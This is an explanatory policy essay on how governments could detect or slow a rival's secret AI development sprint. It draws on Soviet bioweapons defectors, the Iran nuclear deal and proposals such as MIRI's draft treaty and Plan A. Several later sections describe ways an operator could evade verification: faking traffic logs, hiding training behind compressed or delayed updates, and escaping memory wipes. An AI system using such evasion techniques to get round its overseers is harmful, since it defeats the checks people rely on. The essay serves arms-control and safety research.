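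The first senior insider came over in late October 1989. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris and began to describe the scale of the programme, including work on genetically engineered pathogens. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses internal Soviet documents to trace what followed:

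- In December 1989, President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta but did not raise the subject.
- On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow.
- In August 1990, the Soviet foreign minister had talking points for his American counterpart that included "We have no biological weapons."
- In January 1991, American and British experts made their first visits to the sites, and came away more suspicious than before.

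In April 1992, President Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat who later called himself Ken Alibek, defected that autumn. Davis writes that after his defection, the American and British governments were sure enough the programme was continuing that they challenged Russia openly as late as 1993. Western experts never got into some of the defence ministry's own sites.

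About 15 years passed before a senior insider, Pasechnik, came forward. The two governments protested about 200 days after he defected, and their experts did not see a site until more than 14 months after the defection. If he had defected on the first day of a 90-day dash, the protest would have come about 110 days after the dash ended.

That comparison is a little unfair to the intelligence services. Pasechnik had a huge programme to explain, while an engineer might only need to report where some chips went last week. The two governments also had reason to move slowly, because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev. The 15 years of silence are more worrying. The Soviet state kept its secret partly by limiting who officially knew it. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, only about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons, although many others must have guessed.

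### Messages and networks

Intercepted communications could warn of a dash within hours or days if an agency can already read the right channel and knows what to look for. A dash would produce many messages, particularly if a government had to take chips from several cloud companies. IFP recommends that American agencies direct more of their collection at Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders, and the semiconductor and IT companies that serve them.

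Encryption is the obvious obstacle to reading leaders' messages, and people can give the most sensitive orders in person. The messages can also be wrong. The day after the 1990 protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world. A foreign agency that intercepted the letter would have been misled by a genuine secret document from one of the best-informed men in the country.

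Network intrusion, or breaking into the rival's computers, could let an agency read the scheduler's records directly, so it might learn of a change in use within minutes or days. But getting access could take months, and the agency would have to keep it until the dash. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so well-resourced states may be able to break in now.

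An agency is most likely to lose its access just when it needs it. A state that was starting a dash could move the project to an isolated network on the first day. The sudden loss of access would be some evidence of a dash, but a routine security improvement could also cause it. Records can also be false. IFP recommends that American agencies help AI companies mislead foreign industrial spies, and China could do the same. But a false scheduler record would be hard to keep convincing for long, because the engineers need an accurate one to do their jobs.

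An agency also needs people who can interpret what it collects. Someone who doesn't know how developers organise their experiments would learn little from a list of job names. IFP wants a joint team in one place, with access to raw intercepts and source reports and help from outside AI specialists. The team's analysts would look specifically for signs of imminent danger. Working this way could speed up confirmation, because one analyst could compare a source's claim with an intercept and a satellite image on the same day.

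IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part in checking any early agreement, because governments might want a deal before the verification technology is ready. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies who reasonably believe that their employer's activities create a catastrophic danger, and a federal bill introduced in May 2025 would add further protection. These measures help American authorities learn about American companies, but they do little to protect an engineer on a Chinese state project or to help Beijing learn about an American project.

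Rivals would have to agree to a formal programme. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody stood out by staying to talk. Employees could privately check what the operator had declared about their own work.

The delay is then the wait until someone who knows about the dash, and is willing to report it, makes a visit. Suppose each employee visits once every 90 days, with the visits spread evenly. If each person who knows has the same independent chance, *p*, of reporting, and *n* of them have visited since the dash began, then:

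**chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| People who know | Chance that each one reports it | Chance of a report within 14 days | Chance of a report within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 80% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 1% | 27% | 87% |
| 30 | 5% | 21% | 79% |
| 30 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

These percentages are illustrative, and assuming independence is generous because a state would choose loyal people for a dash and could threaten their families, making everyone less willing to talk at once. Baker and colleagues propose asylum and financial rewards to counter this. Such rewards can be large: American securities regulators awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But rewards can also attract false accusations, so inspectors would pay only after confirming a report, possibly long after a short dash had ended.

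Inspectors can interview people who have not volunteered anything. Interviews could be more useful for confirming a signal than for providing the first one. If a site's power use had jumped from 70 to 90 MW, an inspector with the right to demand interviews could question six engineers separately within a day or two and compare their explanations. If interviews followed a fixed schedule, the inspector might have to wait months.

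Staff can rehearse a story, and no reliable lie detector exists. Baker and colleagues advise against developing one because governments could abuse it. Staff can also be honestly mistaken. Some Biopreparat employees heard that their work was civilian, and others that it was for defence. Anyone who believed either account could have passed an interview by answering honestly. Engineers who thought they were training an ordinary commercial model could do the same.

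All these methods depend on people, and automated AI research needs fewer people. Executives and data centre staff would remain, but 30 people instead of 200 might know about a dash. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but would then become another potential whistleblower.

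### What agencies seem to know about foreign AI

There is little public evidence of how well intelligence agencies track rivals' AI. On June 22, 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that advanced AI will transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The statement mainly advises businesses on defending their computers and does not discuss rival states' AI projects. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* adds that the alliance cited no secret sources and that outside experts had been saying much the same for months. The warning is therefore weak evidence that the agencies could detect a dash.

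That week, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had narrowed the gap with the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies anticipated, though the United States was still ahead. Axios does not identify the agencies' forecasts, so it is hard to judge how wrong they were. One of the models it describes, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, switches between models that other companies have made available, so its success is weak evidence of Japan's own computing power. The models were also public, and if agencies misjudged progress that anyone could test, as American officials had with DeepSeek-R1, they would probably find a secret project harder to assess. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have much better models in private.

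The agencies have been more specific about how Chinese companies train their models. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber security agency CISA accused six of these companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

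The advisory makes a substantial claim about a rival's methods, but much of the evidence would have been on American servers, where the companies sent their questions. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February. The advisory does not show that the agencies know what Chinese data centres are running.

Intelligence agencies may know much more than they disclose. The Spectator (1993) reported that no British newspaper had named Pasechnik before January 1993, more than three years after he defected. A good source inside a Chinese laboratory today would be kept at least as secret.

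### Spying that looks like theft

Arnold objects to relying on espionage because spying on a rival's progress can also help a state catch up. Records of what a new method achieved may well include the method itself, so a government that spies to find out whether its rival is dashing could also acquire the means to dash.

A rival that discovered spies would not know what they had come for. It might also fear sabotage, since access to a data centre's network can help spies disrupt the centre as well as watch it. Arnold expects both sides to respond with extreme secrecy, counterespionage and false information that understates their progress. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying because it helped keep nuclear deterrence stable, but he notes that failed missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation.

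Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spying on a rival's AI and preparing to disrupt the rival's technology are part of an intelligence agency's job even when the stakes are low. If they are also right that poor visibility tempts states to strike early, less spying would not necessarily be safer.

Espionage will continue whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, but detecting a two-week dash would take constant access to a rival's most closely guarded projects, which is more provocative than ordinary spying. Better security would not remove the danger. If American laboratories shut out Chinese spies, they would protect their algorithms, but Beijing would lose one of its few ways to learn that a suspicious change in a data centre was harmless.

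## If a change of use is noticed too late, what can be limited instead?

If a government can't count on noticing a two-week dash, it can try to make a dash take much longer. Nuclear arms control has long worked this way. Inspectors watch how states use their equipment, but agreements have also limited the amount of equipment and material, so that a state that broke the rules would still need a long time to make a weapon.

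### How the Iran deal bought a year

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to reach a forbidden capability from its permitted position. For uranium, analysts usually mean the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, leaving out the time to build the bomb itself. Centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines, do the work by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235:

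**breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work the centrifuges can do each month**

In early 2015 Iran's breakout time was two or three months. The deal it made with six world powers that July aimed to raise this to at least a year by limiting both its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and the deal let it enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. Iran also reduced its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, mostly by shipping it to Russia. The stock mattered because low-enriched uranium needs much less further enrichment to reach weapons grade than natural uranium does.

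In AI, chips correspond to the centrifuges, while existing models and known algorithms correspond to the partly enriched uranium. Limiting chips would lengthen a dash much as limiting centrifuges does. But a state can't give up its head start by shipping it abroad, because it could keep a copy of any model it handed over.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect that a state has diverted enough material for a bomb. They depend on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts:

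| Material | Goal for detection | Approximate time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | 1 month | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 3 months | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 1 year | 3 to 12 months |

Even if inspectors met the one-month goal, they could be too late for the most dangerous materials, which is a good reason to limit how much of those materials a state has. Nobody has agreed on similar goals for AI, but a one-month goal would leave time to respond to a 90-day dash but not a 14-day one.

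The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the deal's limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days.

### Pipes and particles at Fordow

A month before Kahl's testimony, inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% there in two cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected by pipes. On January 21, 2023, the inspectors found that the way Iran had connected the two cascades was substantially different from what it had declared. They took samples the next day, and laboratory analysis found particles enriched to 83.7%, not far below the roughly 90% usual for weapons.

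Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels. The agency found no sign that Iran had collected uranium at that level, and by the end of May it had no further questions about the particles. The inspectors had seen the altered pipes during one visit, but the agency needed about four months to establish what the alteration meant, roughly ten times the breakout time that Kahl gave.

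Several things made this change of use visible. The inspectors had a right to enter without warning and a declared layout to compare with what they saw. Iran had to alter physical equipment, and uranium leaves particles that are very hard to clean up completely. The inspectors could also compare the percentage of uranium-235 with the declared level.

AI inspectors would have none of this today. An operator can move chips from customers to research without changing any cabling, and the only traces may be in records that the operator controls. There is also no equivalent of 90% enrichment, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to give its owner a decisive lead. An agreement could provide the access and the declarations, but physical traces are harder to provide. One proposal for AI data centres would create something close to Fordow's pipes.

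### Fewer places to dash from

Governments could put nearly all AI chips in a small number of monitored buildings and forbid large training runs. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty along these lines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training new models:

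| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

The largest publicly known training run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times the upper limit. Further training of existing models would have a lower cap of 10²³ operations.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared building. It would update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A cluster of 16 H100s kept outside the system would need about a week to do 10²² operations at full speed and about two years to do 10²⁴, so training a forbidden model on it would take a long time.

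A state that openly broke the treaty would be in a much better position. At 40% utilisation, the 100,000 chips in the earlier example could do 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The ban on training wouldn't slow it down, because it would still have the chips. Consolidation helps mainly by making the chips easier to watch and disable.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips might make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world decommissioned both its AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. They chose to keep the chips to preserve safe uses of existing models, and are optimistic that good verification and a firm will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

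Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years 16 chips can do what 432 can do now. The draft therefore restricts research on training methods too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Such interviews would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research.

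Scher and colleagues also want governments to act before AI can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training, which they say would take more invasive measures. They accept that the political will for their draft doesn't yet exist, and METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that governments have little time left to adopt it in its present form.

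### Machines that can serve but not train

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let the stock of chips grow, but make most of them hard to use for training. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China would move nearly all their chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors. Its author, Scott Alexander, who also wrote some of Plan A, expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. That seems optimistic for equipment that would have to resist a hostile state.

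A large data centre connects its racks of chips with two networks. A very fast back-end network carries the updates that racks exchange during training, and a front-end network carries customers' requests and the answers. Plan A would remove the back-end network and limit traffic on the front-end one, because the front-end network would otherwise be fast enough for training too.

Suppose each rack can send 10 megabytes a second. If a model has a trillion weights and an update takes one byte per weight, then:

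**time to send one update = 1 trillion bytes ÷ 10 million bytes a second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours**

A training step normally takes around 10 seconds, so this kind of training would become about 10,000 times slower. Ordinary customers would hardly notice the limit, because text needs little bandwidth. According to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a rack of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens a second needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second for its text.

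Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose limiting the data sent between machines to 1 megabyte a second, and tested the idea on four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while generating text averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closer to the limit, peaking at around 700 kilobytes a second.

They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which were easy to detect.

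This is good evidence that the difference between training and inference exists, but weaker evidence that it would remain if a determined operator tried to hide it. The test measured traffic with software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call such measurements trivially easy to fake. An operator facing a hard limit could also spread each burst of traffic over a longer time.

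The size of the slowdown depends heavily on how well operators can compress their updates. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, reduced each update to a 146th of its original size and exchanged updates every 30 steps. Compressed this much, an update for a model with a trillion weights would be about 27 gigabytes. If racks stop calculating while they send their updates, the slowdowns are roughly:

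| How racks exchange updates | Limit of 10 megabytes a second | Limit of 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full update after every step | 10,000 times slower | 100,000 times slower |
| Compressed update every 30 steps | 10 times slower | 90 times slower |
| Compressed update every 500 steps | 1.5 times slower | 6.5 times slower |

A tenfold slowdown would stretch an 80-day training run to more than two years. A 1.5-fold slowdown would add only 40 days, and an operator who sent updates while the chips kept working could avoid even that. There is little evidence that the method in the last row would train a good model across thousands of racks, as Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of chips. But a treaty that depended on the higher limit could fail because of one good paper on distributed training.

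As with the compartmentalisation test, an operator could also get around the limit by doing the inference part of reinforcement learning on the restricted machines and the rest elsewhere. Or it could train only a small part of the model. If 1% of the trillion weights changed, an uncompressed update would take about 17 minutes to send instead of 28 hours.

### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes are meant to stop an operator from gradually training a new model on its racks. Inspectors would periodically have the operator erase everything stored on a rack, then reload only approved models. The operator would lose any training done since the last wipe unless it had already sent the results out.

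An operator could falsely claim to have erased the memory, so the inspector needs proof. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a seed that the inspector supplies. The inspector then asks for the numbers in randomly chosen places and allows too little time to recalculate them. An operator who answers correctly every time has almost certainly overwritten nearly everything. All the memory must be full at once, or the operator could move hidden data from one part to another.

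Amodo Design estimated that wiping a system built around Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, but nobody has wiped one and timed it. The engineers timed how long it took to fill a single one-terabyte drive and scaled the result up to 15 terabytes. Filling the drive took about 95 minutes because its speed dropped sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. They estimate that wiping a GB200 tray (one of the shelves of chips in a rack) without its disks would take about 43 minutes.

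The length of a wipe matters because wipes would have to be frequent. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack could send out a full update for a trillion-weight model in 28 hours, so wiping less than once a day might leave enough time to send one. A daily wipe would leave no time for customers if it took 24 hours, but would use only 3% of the day if it took 43 minutes. Data centres could keep their disks outside the racks, or engineers might speed up the wipe by filling several disks at once.

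Reloading is also a problem, because a one-terabyte model would take 28 hours to load through the same limited connection. The inspector would need a trusted store of approved models with a faster path into the racks, and would have to make sure that nothing else could use that path.

If these problems can be solved, the physical changes would give inspectors some of what they had at Fordow. An operator who wanted to train at full speed would have to reinstall the fast network, which could take weeks or months in a large building. Anyone allowed inside could see the new cables. The work would lengthen the breakout time even if the operator expelled the inspectors on the first day.

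Automated researchers would not need the cables, because their text and code would fit easily within a limit designed for customers. A wipe would do them little harm if they saved their notes elsewhere. Inspectors would have to go back to reading the operator's records and replaying samples to detect them.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A is also meant to speed up the response to a dash. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. A government that detected a violation could withhold the messages, and destroy the buildings if that failed.

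The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of MAIM. Unlike in the original, both sides arrange the means of sabotage in advance. A response took 14 days in the earlier examples, but withholding a message could take minutes, and chips that needed a new message every hour would stop within an hour.

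The data centres are abroad because a country would probably defend any on its own soil, and the fighting could turn into a major war. If the deal broke down, the owner of machines in Mongolia or Canada could destroy them and leave. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of computing power at home, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, so that neither would be left with nothing.

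Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, doubts that the threat would work. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), it argues that before the attack, a cheating state could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, prepare troops to defend the buildings and copy its new models elsewhere. Destroying the machines would then leave the state with a head start in the race to rebuild.

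Forethought worries most about whether the victim would want to carry out the threat. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040, when it has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If both sides destroy everything except their reserves, the United States would have about 80% of what remains and China about 8%. China would go from a bit more than half of the American total to a tenth of it. It would also have to accept huge economic losses, because the plan includes destroying chip factories and robot industries.

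Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also remove the chance to catch a false alarm. Automating the bombing would be reckless with anything like today's instruments, because current workload classifiers often mistake innocent work for training. Withholding messages would be better to automate, because a government could correct a mistake by switching the chips back on.

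The host countries, Canada and Mongolia, would also have their own views about housing facilities that great powers keep there as targets for each other, and either country could change its government or its position. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario assumes the political change its plan requires. He notes that individual Plan A authors give it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

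### More chips, shorter dashes

The name of Forethought's essay comes from its main objection, which is that Plan A would fill the world with fuel for a later dash. The deal holds back new algorithms from about 2030 while the stock of computing power keeps growing. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI research feeding on itself) about five times as fast. If it would have taken a year in 2030, then:

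| Year the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed compared with 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

The fastest governments in the earlier examples needed 11 days, including one day to get the first signal. In 2033, they would finish with about four days to spare. In 2040, even the first signal would come too late. The cheating state could also start using every algorithm the deal had banned, which might leave even less time.

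The fivefold figure is uncertain but plausible, because it falls between two estimates. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much computing power for experiments makes research 2.8 times as fast. If the state also runs ten times as many automated researchers, and the added ones are as useful as the first, research becomes ten times as fast.

The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much time a smaller stock would buy. A fivefold change for every tenfold change in compute means that:

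**new length of dash = old length × (old stock ÷ new stock)^0.7**

Halving the stock would lengthen a 90-day dash to about 146 days. To lengthen it to the year that negotiators wanted from Iran, governments would have to cut the stock to about a seventh of its size. For a 14-day dash, they would have to cut it to about a hundredth. Neither cut is likely while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips. But the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year, and by this formula another year of such growth would roughly halve the length of a dash. An agreement that only stopped further growth would therefore be quite valuable.

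Forethought tentatively prefers to start by halting new chips and chip factories while developers slowly improve their algorithms. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that started with a hardware limit could later allow more chips if verification worked well. If they let hardware grow first and verification worked badly, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that many people depended on. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's release of Plan A, one participant guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply could often gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving.

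The case for Plan A's choice is serious, and Forethought accepts much of it. With plenty of computing power, developers can use large, inefficient models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. If chips are scarce, developers have more reason to use models that reason in strings of numbers, which are harder to check. Relying on chips also limits how much a secret project could gain from leaked algorithms.

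Continued growth might also help keep governments in the deal, because their citizens would benefit from the growth. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Iran deal barely lasted two years and that the last American–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and argues that governments should get what they want from an AI agreement within a decade or two. This supports moving quickly, but it also strengthens Forethought's objection, because if deals usually collapse, the speed of a dash afterwards matters a great deal.

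A hardware limit looks better if only warning time matters. It slows a dash even if nobody notices, while Plan A depends on someone noticing a violation and acting at once. The comparison is much closer for someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of their AI, because the developers may need the extra computing power to make it safe.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

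None of these arrangements would work without the United States and China, which have so far agreed mainly to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

In September, the US and China went further and agreed to set up a direct line of communication for AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). They also created a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The name reflects the leaders' agreement to call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) explains in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The next high-level exchange was due by November.

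Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), but gave few details.

As announced, none of this covers compute. The two governments have not agreed to limit their chips, declare their data centres or let inspectors in. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that disagreements over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. Those controls slow the growth of China's stock of chips but don't limit America's, so they don't make an American dash take longer.

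The incident channel could still be useful. If American analysts saw a Chinese data centre's power use jump from 70 to 90 MW, officials could ask about it the same day, and an honest answer with some evidence might save weeks of checking. But the other side could lie with little consequence. The channel would be more useful if both countries had already declared their large data centres and what they normally ran, because officials could then ask about a particular building and compare the answer with its declaration.
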